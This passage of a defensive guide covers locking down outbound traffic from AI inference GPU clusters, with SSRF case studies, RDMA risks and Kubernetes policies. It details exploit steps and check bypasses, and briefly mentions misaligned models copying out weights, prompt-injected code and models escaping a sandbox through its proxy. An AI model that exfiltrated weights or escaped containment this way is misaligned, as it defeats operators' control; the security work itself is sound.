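# Restricting outbound traffic from AI inference servers and protecting GPU nodes from a compromised neighbour

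## The parts of an inference cluster and where an attacker may stand

An inference server is a machine or process that runs a trained AI model and answers requests. A small model fits on one graphics processor (GPU), but a large one needs several, so operators buy GPU nodes and join them into a cluster. Each node is a physical server that usually holds eight GPUs and their network cards. The nodes hold the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produced. They also hold the user's text during a conversation.

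To protect that material, an operator must control outgoing traffic, called egress, by deciding which outside addresses a node may contact and how much data may leave. The operator must also limit what an intruder on one node can learn from its neighbours. Both tasks depend on how the machines connect, and some connections in an inference cluster are unusual for an ordinary data centre. Some let one machine read another's memory without involving the second machine's operating system.

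### The path of one request

A language model handles a request in two phases: prefill, in which it processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, in which it generates the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key vector and a value vector, which the model uses to process later tokens. The server keeps these vectors in GPU memory as the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text at each step.

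Prefill strains a GPU's arithmetic and decode strains its memory bandwidth, as *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) explains, so many operators run the two on separate machines. *ARK* (2026) calls this split "common practice". The open-source serving systems vLLM and SGLang both support it, and it is central to the design of two newer projects, NVIDIA Dynamo and llm-d. The split doesn't always help, though. In tests reported in NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide*, it raised a small model's throughput by 22% on prompts of 8,000 tokens but gave almost no gain on prompts of 1,000.

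Of these systems, llm-d is a fair sample of how a request travels. Its documentation page, llm-d's *Disaggregated Serving*, gives the order of events. The user's encrypted connection ends at a gateway, and then:

1. The gateway passes details of the request to an endpoint picker, which selects a decode worker. If that worker already has most of the prompt in its KV cache, perhaps from an earlier turn of the same conversation, it handles the request alone. Otherwise the picker selects a prefill worker too.
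2. The gateway sends the prompt to the decode node, with the prefill worker's address in a header. A helper process on the decode node, the routing sidecar, forwards the prompt to the prefill node and caps the output there at one token.
3. The prefill node computes the KV cache for the prompt and replies with the information that the decode node needs to locate it.
4. The decode node copies the cache straight out of the prefill node's GPU memory.
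5. The decode node generates the answer token by token, and the answer goes back through the sidecar and the gateway to the user.

So a long prompt crosses the cluster three times: as text from the gateway to the decode node, as text again from the decode node to the prefill node, and as KV cache back to the decode node. Long conversations cross more often. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, two well-known serving systems, Mooncake and DeepSeek's, send the KV cache for the whole conversation so far to a decode machine at every turn.

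Either node can start the cache transfer in step 4. *Networking for Distributed Inference in llm-d* (Kannan, Schour and colleagues) describes a pull, in which the decode node reads the prefill node's memory. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a production-tested push, in which the prefill node writes the cache into the decode node's memory as it finishes each layer. The choice determines whether a node must let its partner read or write some of its memory, and therefore whether a hijacked partner can initially steal data or tamper with it.

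### The networks underneath

Oracle, which rents GPU clusters to customers, divides a cluster's wiring into three networks. The frontend network connects nodes to storage, to other services and, where the operator allows it, to the internet. The backend network carries the fast traffic between nodes. The third network links GPUs directly to one another, within one server or across a few servers.

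Real clusters are divided further. The reference design in NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* has a separate storage network and an isolated network for the management controllers, which let an administrator operate a server remotely. Its "in-band" network carries both internet access and the provisioning traffic that installs the nodes, so an operator who tightens outbound rules there can break provisioning.

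The backend network uses RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which network cards copy memory between machines without either operating system handling the data. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) describes the steps. A program registers a region of memory with its network card and receives a key for that region. It sends the key and the region's address to its partner over an ordinary connection. The partner's card can then read or write the region directly, without involving the processor of the machine that holds the memory.

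RDMA commonly runs over either InfiniBand, a network technology separate from Ethernet, or RoCE, which carries the same operations over Ethernet. Oracle describes InfiniBand as a product of supercomputing, where many users share a machine but nobody expects them to attack each other. It reports having to rethink InfiniBand's security before giving customers full control of nodes on the network. NVIDIA says its SuperPOD design does not currently support multiple tenants, meaning separate customers on one cluster.

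The KV cache is sent over RDMA mainly because RDMA is faster than the ordinary network software, where firewalls and standard encryption already work. With plain TCP, the internet's usual transport protocol, NVIDIA saw users wait about 98 seconds for the first token, against an expected added delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds over InfiniBand. That comparison somewhat overstates RDMA's advantage, because a good part of TCP's slowness comes from poor software. Kannan and colleagues moved data between GPUs over TCP at 0.55 GB/s with one transfer library and at nearly 4.9 GB/s with another. RDMA on the same network cards reached about 12 GB/s, which is still about two and a half times as fast as the better TCP result, and the difference adds directly to the user's wait.

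GPUs are linked directly to each other for tensor parallelism, which splits a model too big for one GPU across several. Each GPU stores a slice of every layer, computes its share and swaps partial results with the others before the next layer can start. These swaps happen for every token, so they need a faster connection than a network card. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs in a server or rack, moves 450 to 900 GB/s by NVIDIA's figures, compared with 20 to 50 GB/s for InfiniBand.

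Kubernetes, the usual software for scheduling work on a cluster, runs programs in isolated units called pods. According to NVIDIA's guide, NVLink cannot be used between pods, so prefill and decode workers exchange the KV cache through network cards even when they are on the same physical node.

### A running example

In an example cluster, two prefill nodes and two decode nodes serve a model with 400 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 400 GB of weights. Each node has eight GPUs, and each GPU has its own 400 Gb/s port on the backend network.

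The hardware is available off the shelf. NVIDIA's DGX B200 server has eight GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory in total and eight network cards of that speed. Tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs puts 50 GB of weights on each, leaving about 1,040 GB per node for KV caches and working memory.

Some arithmetic on this cluster will be useful:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Complete copies of the weights in GPU memory | 4, one per node |
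| One backend port | 50 GB/s |
| All eight backend ports of a node | 400 GB/s |
| Time to move the weights through one port | 8 seconds |
| Time to move the weights through all eight | 1 second |
| Time to move an 8 GB KV cache through one port | 0.16 seconds |

These are theoretical line rates, but real transfers come close. Kannan and colleagues measured about 49.5 GB/s on a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand link, using payloads of 1 to 8 GB, chosen to match the KV caches of medium and long prompts.

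The first row deserves the most attention. Every node holds the whole model, so an attacker needs to compromise only one of the four to steal it. Isolating the nodes from each other doesn't protect the weights on a node that is already compromised, but it can still protect the other nodes' prompts and the weights of any different model on a neighbouring node.

### What an attacker would want

The model weights are an attacker's obvious target. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that inference exposes them more than training does. During training the weights keep changing and stay inside a few tightly run clusters, while a finished model sits unchanged in GPU memory for long periods, often on rented machines. A competitor who obtains the weights can run the model for little more than the cost of electricity and hardware.

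Prompts and outputs come next. Users paste contracts, source code and medical histories into their prompts. Outputs are also valuable because a rival can train a model on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI labs against the most capable states, gives this risk as one of its reasons for protecting outputs.

The KV cache should be grouped with the prompts as sensitive data, although it looks like meaningless numbers. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) recovered users' text from it in *Shadow in the Cache*. Their most general attack guesses the prompt one token at a time. It runs each candidate through a local copy of the model and keeps the one whose cache entry matches the stolen entry. The attacker needs the model's weights for this, but any node in the running example has them. Luo and colleagues add that systems almost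 always send the cache between nodes unencrypted, because operators won't accept the delay encryption adds.

Credentials attract less attention than other targets on a node, but they are often more useful to an attacker. A node needs passwords or tokens to fetch model files, write logs and call other services, and each of these may give access to systems well outside the cluster.

Altering a model's responses can be worth as much to an attacker as theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) lists manipulation alongside theft and misuse. An attacker who can change responses could insert a flaw into code the model writes for a customer, or change an instruction that the customer's software then carries out automatically.

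### Four attacker positions

How much of this an attacker can get depends on where they stand. Four positions cover most cases, listed here roughly from least to most powerful.

A *fetch-only attacker* can't run code and can only make the server request an address they choose, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Many services accept a link to an image and download it for the model, so the attacker can supply a link to something internal instead. A common target is the metadata service, an address from which a cloud machine gets its configuration and temporary credentials. The defence starts with listing the addresses the server needs and refusing requests to all others.

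A *container attacker* runs code inside the container (the isolated package in which the serving software runs), perhaps through a bug in that software or a malicious model file. They can get everything the serving process has, including its slice or copy of the weights, the prompts passing through it and its credentials. They probably get access to the backend network too, because operators who follow NVIDIA's guide give the container direct access to RDMA devices and permission to lock memory in place for them. One of the guide's sample configurations also runs the process as root (the administrator account) within the container. The operator then has to consider how much data can leave and which features of the serving software reach other nodes.

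A *root attacker* has administrator rights on the node itself, gained either by escaping from a container or by renting the machine, which is the case Oracle plans for. The attacker can switch off any firewall that runs in the node's own operating system and copy any encryption key in its memory. Oracle found that root could even change the hardware identifier that an InfiniBand network uses to tell one card from another. What the node can read from the cluster network therefore matters a great deal, and the rules that separate it from other tenants have to sit somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

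A *network attacker* controls a switch, a network manager or a DPU, which is a network card with its own processor and operating system. An attacker who controls the network manager can change every network boundary in the cluster. On InfiniBand, the manager is a program called the Subnet Manager, which sets the groups in which cards may communicate. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) makes the general point that central control simplifies segmentation but makes the controller a priority target. The network attacker is the main reason to encrypt traffic inside the cluster, and is also why it matters which device holds the keys.

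The top of the ranking is approximate, because someone who controls one switch sees only the traffic that passes through it and cannot read GPU memory as a root attacker can. Jain and colleagues also include physical intruders. This list omits them because stopping a probe on a server's internal wiring depends more on locks and tamper-resistant hardware than on network rules.

The attacker can also be a model. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. A model with a web-fetching tool has the same access as the fetch-only attacker, and one that can run code has the same access as an attacker inside a container.

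### Segmentation and encryption in transit

Segmentation divides a network so that machines in one part cannot connect to machines in another. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), guidance from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, applies the idea to small groups of resources, so that an intruder who compromises one can reach few others. NSA cites the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, a standard cautionary example. A heating contractor had a legitimate reason to use Target's corporate network but not to reach its payment terminals. Criminals stole the contractor's login, used it to enter the network and went on to the terminals, where they took the details of about 40 million cards.

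Encryption in transit scrambles data before it leaves one machine and unscrambles it at the other end. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* adds two checks, one to confirm who is at the other end and one to confirm that nobody altered the data on the way, and says the combination removes the need to trust the lower layers of the network. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards institute NIST, says all communication should be secured in this way, even on an organisation's own premises.

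Segmentation restricts where packets can go, and encryption keeps anyone without the key from reading them. Encrypted links would not have stopped the attackers who breached Target, because they logged in with a valid password. Segmentation does not protect against a switch on a permitted path that copies the traffic it carries. The two overlap a little, since a machine without the right key cannot impersonate a legitimate partner even if its packets arrive.

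In the running example, suppose the operator puts the four nodes in a segment of their own. A fifth node can no longer address them, but an attacker who controls a switch between them can still read every KV cache that passes through it, because the traffic is unencrypted. If the operator then wants to encrypt the backend traffic, the usual tools won't work, because RDMA bypasses the part of the operating system where they run, as Inavolu and Hasan note. The network card, a DPU or the serving software must encrypt it instead. Encryption stops the attacker on the switch from reading the caches, but an attacker with root on a decode node can still read every cache sent to that node, because the node must decrypt them to use them. Whether that attacker can also read traffic between the other three nodes depends on whether those packets can be made to reach the compromised node and whether all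 four nodes share one key.

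## Which outside addresses an inference server needs

Most inference servers need no outside address, and none should be able to contact arbitrary internet addresses. NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* gives instructions for running NIM, the company's packaged inference server, with no outbound connection and no API keys. Serving software still makes outside connections unless someone configures it not to.

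Before blocking outbound traffic, an operator has to find out what each connection is for. Some connections can be made once, before the server starts. Others can go to an internal mirror, a copy of the outside source kept on the operator's own network. Links in users' requests and calls to outside tools are harder to restrict because nobody can list their addresses in advance. A separate machine with no access to the weights or internal systems should handle them.

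### Downloads, licences and logs

Model weights are the largest download and one of the easiest to move to another machine. NVIDIA's NIM container doesn't include them. At start-up it looks in a local cache and, if the model isn't there, downloads it, provided it has a network connection and credentials. In NVIDIA's two-phase procedure, a machine with internet access downloads the files, the operator copies them across (on a physical disk if necessary), and the inference server loads the local copy.

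NVIDIA tells operators not to set the download credentials on the inference server. That is good advice, because when vLLM runs on several nodes under the scheduling system Ray, it copies almost every environment variable from the main process to the workers. According to vLLM's *Security*, that includes any Hugging Face token or cloud storage key the operator hasn't excluded.

A mirror also saves time. If each of the four nodes in the running example downloaded its own 400 GB copy, the 1.6 TB total would take about 21 minutes on a 10 Gb/s internet link. One download to a mirror takes about five minutes, and the nodes then copy the files over the storage network. The drawback is that a missing cache now causes an outage instead of a delay. NVIDIA warns of one such case, in which NIM can't find a saved description of the model, tries to rebuild it from the internet and fails. An operator should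 restart a node with the internet blocked before relying on this setup.

Attackers can misuse a model download function that is left switched on. Ollama, a popular program for running models on your own hardware, accepts a web address in place of a model's name and requires no password by default. In *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon*, Zenity Labs reported that its honeypots (decoy servers) received a few dozen requests in March and April 2026, each instructing Ollama to contact a domain that the sender was watching. A campaign using the same trick had peaked at 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas 2025, according to GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning.

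GreyNoise thinks researchers or bug-bounty hunters were probably behind the campaign it observed, while Zenity Labs suspects malicious intent because other firms had already flagged the source addresses as malicious. Neither company saw the senders do more than test whether the trick worked. But the same function could also fetch a poisoned model from an attacker's server, and blocking outbound traffic would stop both uses.

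Container images, which package the serving software, can come from an internal registry. DataRobot's *NVIDIA NIM air-gap deployment guide* has operators copy the images to that registry and put the model weights in internal object storage. The host's software fetches the image before the serving process starts, so only the host needs permission to reach the registry.

Operators who use NVIDIA's vGPU software, which gives virtual machines access to physical GPUs, need to plan for licence checks. NVIDIA offers a cloud licence service and a version that runs in the operator's own data centre. According to VMware, the cloud service needs outbound internet access on ports 80 and 443, while the in-house version needs computing resources and maintenance. NVIDIA says a machine with no network connection can read its licence from a local file. An operator who has closed every other route to the internet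 should probably choose the in-house version, despite the maintenance.

Logs have to leave the node, or an intruder could erase the only copy. They can go to a collector inside the network, which forwards them if the operator uses an outside logging service.

By default, vLLM sends usage statistics when it starts, including the cloud provider, the hardware, the model's architecture and some settings, then sends another message every 10 minutes. Hugging Face's text-generation-inference, another serving system, sends one every 15 minutes when it runs in a Docker container, according to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*. The standard fields in vLLM's messages describe hardware and software, and none are for prompts. But regular, legitimate outside traffic makes a suspicious connection harder to spot. Setting the environment variable VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1 turns off vLLM's messages.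 If a firewall blocks them first, vLLM ignores the failure and keeps running.

### An image link that points inward

Links to pictures and audio in users' requests are harder to handle, because the server can't fetch the files at start-up and a mirror can't hold every file a user might link to.

They also open the server to the fetch-only attacker's method, SSRF. LMDeploy, a serving toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a simple example, CVE-2026-33626 (CVE numbers are public identifiers for software flaws). The advisory in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes an attack that goes like this:

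1. The attacker sends an ordinary chat request with a question and an image link. LMDeploy asks for no API key by default, so anyone who can reach the server can do this.
2. The link contains 169.254.169.254, the usual address of a cloud machine's metadata service. The attacker can't reach that service from outside, but the server can.
3. LMDeploy's image loader checks that the link begins with "http" and fetches it. It doesn't check whether the address is public, private or the server itself.
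4. The metadata service receives a request from its own machine and answers it, potentially with temporary credentials for the operator's cloud account.

It is less clear how much of that answer reaches the attacker. The advisory lists stolen credentials as the result, but its demonstration only proves that the server will send a request to an address the tester chose. The loader may well reject a page of text because it isn't a valid image, and what leaks would then depend on the error message. Even from an uninformative error, the attacker can sometimes learn whether a port is open.

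The cloud-security company Sysdig set up a honeypot running the vulnerable version. In *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), Sysdig reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. No public exploit code existed at the time. Sysdig argues that the advisory named the faulty file and the missing check, which is enough for a person or a language model to write an exploit, but it has no evidence of how this attacker did it.

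The figure depends on when counting starts. LMDeploy's project page had carried the advisory since 18 April 2026, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig excludes that period because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search. A honeypot also records only attacks on itself, so someone may have attacked a real server sooner.

The session lasted about eight minutes and contained ten requests. Six used the image loader:

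| Time on 22 April (UTC) | Where the image link pointed | What the attacker probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 03:35 | The metadata service | Cloud credentials |
| 03:37 | Port 6379 on the server itself | Redis, a data store often used for caching |
| 03:41 | An outside domain that reports every visit | Proof that the server could reach the internet |
| 03:43 | Port 8080 on the server itself | An administration page or proxy |
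| 03:43 | Port 3306 on the server itself | A MySQL database |
| 03:43 | Port 80 on the server itself | A web server |

With the other four, the attacker looked at the front page, fetched the list of API functions, tried a second model and attempted to cut the link between a prefill machine and a decode machine. The target was a decoy, so nobody lost any credentials. One session from one address doesn't show how common such attacks are, but it is useful evidence of what an attacker tries first.

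A firewall at the edge of the operator's network would have stopped only one of the six image links, the one to the outside domain. Requests for four of the others never left the server, and the last went to the metadata service, which isn't on the internet either. So restricting outbound traffic, as Sysdig recommends, is necessary but not enough. For the metadata service, Sysdig's first choice is to require Amazon's newer protocol, in which a program must use a different type of request to get a token before it can read anything. LMDeploy's image loader couldn't send that type of request.

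LMDeploy's developers added an address check in version 0.12.3, but in July a researcher disclosed a way around it, CVE-2026-63764. According to OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764*, the attacker links to a public web server, which passes the check, and that server replies with a redirect to an internal address. LMDeploy followed the redirect without checking again. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version through 0.14.0 as vulnerable. The developers fixed the code two days after the disclosure, but no released version contained the fix when OX Security wrote about it.

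### Four flaws in vLLM

vLLM's developers have had to fix the same kind of problem four times. The first flaw was CVE-2025-6242, which they disclosed in October 2025. vLLM fetched media from any host a user named, as the advisory in OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) explains. In response the developers added an allowlist of domains, which the operator sets when starting the server. An operator who sets nothing gets no protection: the code reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM*, a security company's copy of a later advisory, skips the check when the list is empty.

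CVE-2026-24779, from January 2026, is a way to bypass vLLM's allowlist. vLLM used one Python library to extract the hostname from a link and check it against the list, then passed the original link to a second library, which extracted the hostname again and made the connection. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026), the two libraries follow different standards and handle backslashes differently. An attacker could therefore write a link that the first library read as pointing to a permitted host and the second read as pointing to an internal one. According to *CVE-2026-24779 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, version 0.14.1 contains the patch.

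The patch made the check read links the same way as the second library. But vLLM has a separate function for fetching many downloads at once, which uses a third library with its own rules for reading links. OSV's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026), published in March, records that this difference allowed the same bypass.

The batch runner, a tool that works through a file of requests, had no check on addresses (CVE-2026-34753). Anyone who could edit the file could replace the link to an audio recording with an internal address. NVD's *CVE-2026-34753 Detail* lists the flaw as present from version 0.16.0 until the fix in 0.19.0. So the unchecked code appeared in a release after the developers had added the allowlist and repaired it once. The allowlist now covers the batch runner too.

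In July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported a similar fault in another serving system, SGLang, which fetched image links without checking them. No patch was available at the time. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63086* (2026) records the same fault in text-generation-inference, which also followed redirects.

This check is hard to get right, even for careful programmers, because it examines the text of a link, while the connection goes to a numerical address. In between, a library parses the link, a name server translates the hostname into an address, and the remote server may send a redirect. The fix that LMDeploy's advisory suggests has a gap at the translation step. It looks up the hostname and approves the address, but the download library then looks the name up again, so an attacker who controls the name server can give a public address the first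 time and an internal one the second. Programmers also have to repeat the check in every function that fetches anything.

A check in the application therefore can't be the only one. It is still worth having, because it adds almost no overhead and LMDeploy's later address check would have blocked the five image links in that session that pointed to internal addresses. A vLLM operator should fill in the allowlist and set VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0, which stops the server from following redirects.

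According to the October 2025 advisory, an orchestrator such as llm-d can't easily tell the requests vLLM makes for its own purposes from those a malicious user triggers, which is an argument against moving this job outside the application. But once the downloads, licence checks and logs have moved elsewhere, vLLM has no outside requests of its own to make, so every request to the internet is suspicious and the operator can block them all. Internal addresses are harder to block because the server needs some of them. The operator can avoid this problem by stopping the inference server from fetching users' links.

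### A separate fetching service

The simplest solution is to accept no links and have users upload their files. For a product that must accept links, the operator can set up a small separate service to fetch them. Sysdig suggests part of this as an emergency measure, a proxy in front of the server that removes or rewrites image links. A full version would work as follows:

1. The gateway finds a link in a request and passes it to the fetching service.
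2. The service looks up the hostname and refuses any private or reserved address. It connects to the exact address it checked, and does the same again after every redirect.
3. It downloads the file with limits on time and size, and checks that the file really is an image or a recording.
4. The gateway puts the file itself into the request in place of the link and sends the request to the GPU node.

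The service runs on a machine with no GPU, model weights or cloud credentials, and the network blocks it from reaching internal systems except to reply to the gateway. If an attacker finds another parser bug, the forged request comes from a machine that can reach very little of the internal network. vLLM's own limits of 256 MB for a download and about 179 million pixels for an image are a sensible starting point for step 3. They guard against small files that expand to fill the server's memory.

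Files inside a request are normally encoded in base64, which makes them a third larger. A 9 MB photograph becomes 12 MB, which is still tiny compared with an 8 GB KV cache. A bigger drawback is that the operator has to run another service, which has access to users' pictures and links, some of which contain temporary passwords. The service can also still send requests to outside addresses, so anyone who can choose the links it requests can hide a little data in them.

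### Tool calls

A tool call lets a model search the web, run code or query a database. The model writes out the tool's name and inputs, another program runs the tool, and the result comes back to the model as text. The model therefore doesn't need a network connection to make a tool call. The other program can run anywhere, so there is no reason to run it on a GPU node.

vLLM enables no tools by default, but it does offer a demonstration set with a web browser and a Python interpreter. The interpreter runs code that the model has written inside a Docker container, and vLLM warns that this container has no network isolation by default. The code may be able to reach the local network, the metadata service and the channels that GPU nodes use to talk to each other. Since a malicious web page or document can influence what a model writes, the operator should assume that an attacker will sometimes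 be the real author of the code.

It is safer to run the tools in a sandbox on separate machines, under the same restrictions as the fetching service. Some tools need access to internal systems, such as a company's document store. These should run apart from anything that can reach the open internet, so that one hijacked tool can't both read the documents and send them out. Keeping the model's weights out of the sandbox also helps against the misaligned model that worries Thiergart and colleagues, because the model can't copy out weights that its tools can't reach.

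### When an operator wants open egress

Some operators have good reasons to leave outbound access open. A product that summarises any page a user links to can't work from a list of approved domains, and neither can an agent that browses the web to compare prices. Developers may want to try a new model on the day it comes out and install whatever packages it needs, but with an allowlist they have to file a request and wait. A missing entry can also take down a service. The evidence of harm is fairly limited too, since the attacks that Sysdig, Zenity Labs and GreyNoise recorded were all on decoys, and most were only tests.

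The GPU node doesn't need open internet access, even though the products and agents do. On other machines, a fetching service can visit any public page and a sandboxed browser can follow any link, and the user won't notice which machine made the connection. The evidence on how often attacks succeed is thin, but that matters less when the GPU node holds a complete copy of a valuable model and everything its users are typing.

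Development is the harder case because a mirror doesn't remove the delay. Developers can have a separate cluster with open egress, as long as it holds no production weights, user prompts or credentials that work elsewhere. A small team with one server and a freely available model has no weights to protect and may reasonably decide that a mirror isn't worth running. It still has prompts and credentials to protect, so it should at least turn off link fetching and block the metadata service.

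### The destination table

Suppose the operator in the running example owns the four nodes, runs them without virtual machines and lets users send images by link. The nodes also need to look up internal hostnames and keep their clocks correct, but internal servers can handle both. As the table shows, the four nodes then don't need to reach any outside addresses.

| Purpose | What a GPU node may contact | Where any outside connection happens |
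|---|---|---|
| Weights | Internal object store, read-only, at start-up | A staging machine that downloads and checks each release once |
| Container images | Internal registry, from the host only | The same staging machine |
| GPU licences | Nothing (an internal licence server if the operator adds vGPU software) | Nowhere |
| Logs and performance data | Internal collector | The collector, if it forwards to an outside service |
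| Usage statistics | Nothing; turned off | Nowhere |
| Hostnames and time | Internal name server and time server | Those servers |
| Images and audio sent as links | Nothing; the files arrive inside the request | The fetching service |
| Tool calls | Nothing; the call goes back through the gateway | The tool sandbox |
| Prompts, answers and KV caches | The gateway and the other three nodes | Nowhere |
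| Cloud metadata service, if the operator later rents nodes | Nothing from the serving container | Nowhere |
| Anything else | Nothing | Nowhere, until someone adds a row and gives a reason |

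## How to block all other outbound connections

The destination table takes effect only when a device or program drops every packet the table doesn't permit. An operator can drop these packets at several points between the serving process and the internet. A rule on the node stops an attacker inside a container, but an attacker with root on the node can delete it, so stopping a root attacker requires a rule outside the node.

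| Control | What it inspects | Strongest attacker it stops | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes network policy | Address, port and protocol | Container attacker | No fee, but the cluster's network plugin must support it |
| Name-based rule on the node | The same, after translating names into addresses | Container attacker | Upkeep of the list, sometimes a paid add-on |
| Host firewall | Address, port, protocol and the sender's user account | Container attacker | Upkeep on every node |
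| Cloud firewall | Address, port and protocol | Root attacker | No extra charge on Amazon's cloud |
| Forward proxy | Hostname, or the full link if it decrypts traffic | Root attacker, if the node has no other way out | A server to run, patch and watch |
| Private connection to cloud storage | The service or the account | Root attacker | Often a fee |
| No route to the internet | Nothing | Root attacker | Mirrors and internal services |

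A network attacker who controls the device that applies a rule can undo it.

The four nodes in the running example don't need to reach any outside addresses, so the operator should give them no route to the internet. The operator should also add a network policy inside the cluster, which is free and limits which internal systems a hijacked container can reach. The other controls matter mostly for machines that do connect to outside addresses, such as the staging machine and the log collector.

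### Why users still get their answers

An inference server sends answers to users all day, yet the operator can forbid it to open a single outside connection. This works because most firewalls are stateful, meaning that they keep a record of who started each connection:

1. The gateway opens a connection to the serving port on a GPU node. An inbound rule permits it, and the firewall records the addresses and ports at both ends.
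2. The node sends its answer. The packets match the record, so the firewall lets them out without consulting the outbound rules.
3. An intruder on the node tries to open a connection to an outside server. No record matches, the outbound rules don't list that server, and the firewall drops the packet.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) security groups, its cloud firewalls, let replies out automatically, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* explains. Kubernetes network policies do too.

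The inbound rules also have to be strict. If outsiders can connect to a program that an intruder has left listening on the node, the firewall will treat the stolen data as a reply and let it out. vLLM's developers advise blocking all incoming connections except those to the API server's port, and opening the ports for internal communication only to trusted machines. An intruder can still hide data in ordinary answers to users, which calls for limits on volume.

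On AWS, changing a firewall rule doesn't cut connections that the firewall already tracks. On older machine types, and on the P6e-GB200 GPU machines, the firewall tracks an idle connection for 432,000 seconds (five days) by default. An operator who closes the outbound rules during a break-in may therefore leave the intruder connected. AWS suggests using a network ACL, a separate filter that doesn't track connections and so cuts existing ones at once. Because it doesn't track connections, the ACL also needs its own rule to let replies out.

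Removing the usual open outbound rule makes the firewall track every connection, and a machine that reaches its limit on tracked connections drops packets. A GPU node behind a gateway has few connections, so the gateway is more likely to reach that limit.

### A deny-by-default policy, line by line

A pod can connect to anything until a policy applies to it. This policy, adapted from Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, takes that freedom away:

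```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-outbound
  namespace: inference
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
```

- `apiVersion` and `kind` tell Kubernetes that this is a network policy and which version of the format it uses.
- `metadata` introduces the labels. The name is for people to read. The namespace is a named group of objects in the cluster, and the policy affects only pods in that group.
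- `spec` introduces the rules themselves.
- `podSelector: {}` chooses the pods. Empty braces mean every pod in the namespace, including any that someone adds later.
- `policyTypes` with the entry `Egress` puts those pods under outbound control and leaves inbound connections alone.

The policy blocks all outbound traffic because it has no `egress` section, which would list the permitted destinations. This includes hostname lookups, so most clusters need a second policy that allows traffic to the internal name server. In the running example, the second policy would also list the other three nodes, the object store and the log collector.

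Kubernetes adds network policies together, so one policy cannot block traffic that another allows. If a colleague later adds an "allow all" policy to the same namespace, the pods can make any outbound connection again, even though the deny policy is still there. An auditor therefore has to read every policy in the namespace to confirm that outbound traffic is blocked.

The policy can't block all traffic. A pod can always contact the node it runs on, so a hijacked container may be able to use any service listening there. The policy is only certain to block the transport protocols TCP, UDP and SCTP. Whether it also blocks ICMP, which the "ping" command uses, depends on the plugin. It also can't be relied on to block RDMA, which bypasses the operating system.

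### Rules that use names instead of addresses

Outside services change their addresses often, so a rule that lists addresses soon breaks. Some network plugins, including Cilium, accept a hostname instead. Cilium's guide *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* shows a policy that lets a pod contact only api.github.com. When the pod looks up that name, Cilium's proxy reads the answer, and Cilium permits connections to the address it contains. In the guide's test, a request to api.github.com succeeds and one to support.github.com times out. Changing the rule to `*.github.com` permits both, but not github.com itself, because the pattern matches only subdomains.

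The plugin still enforces name-based rules by address, so they have all the limitations of address-based ones, as Cilium's *Layer 3 Examples* warns. They also depend on the name server returning correct addresses. Calico, another plugin, trusts the cluster's own name server by default, according to Tigera's *DNS policy*, so an attacker who can alter that server's answers may be able to get any address approved.

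On Azure's Kubernetes service, rules based on domain names are part of a paid add-on, and Microsoft warns that pods using them may slow down above 1,000 requests a second. That is a good reason not to use these rules on GPU nodes that have no outside domains to allow.

### Firewalls on the host and beyond it

A host firewall runs in the node's operating system. It can cover programs that run outside any pod, which a network policy doesn't.

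A cloud firewall runs on the provider's equipment, outside the virtual machine, so it keeps working when an attacker has root. The attacker can still get around it if the node holds cloud credentials that allow editing the rules. AWS charges nothing extra for security groups, but their default outbound rule allows all traffic, so the operator has to remove that rule.

On owned hardware, a switch or a DPU can do the same job, but the DPU only helps if the node can't control it. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) point out in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs trust the host by default, so root on the node can reach the processor that applies the firewall rules. They checked only a handful of companies that rent out GPU clusters and found this access open on at least one machine. NVIDIA's "zero-trust" mode blocks it.

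### A proxy as the only way out

A forward proxy makes outside connections on behalf of other machines. A client requests a site by name, and the proxy checks the name against a list, looks up the address and connects. It can therefore distinguish between two sites that share an address.

DoiT, a cloud consultancy, compares several products that filter by name. Squid is a proxy that operators run themselves. AWS Network Firewall inspects packets as they pass and can filter by domain, while Google's Secure Web Gateway can filter by full URL. Filtering encrypted traffic by URL requires decrypting it, so the operator has to install the proxy's certificate on every client, and anyone who breaks into the proxy can read the traffic.

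A proxy restricts only the programs that use it, so the network must block every other route. The proxy then becomes the obvious target for attack. OpenAI (2026) reported that AI models under test had escaped from an isolated environment through the package proxy that was its only exit. Operators should patch a proxy as urgently as an internet-facing server and give the proxy as little access to the rest of the network as possible.

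The inference nodes in the running example don't need a proxy, because the staging machine does their downloading.

### Private storage connections and removing the route

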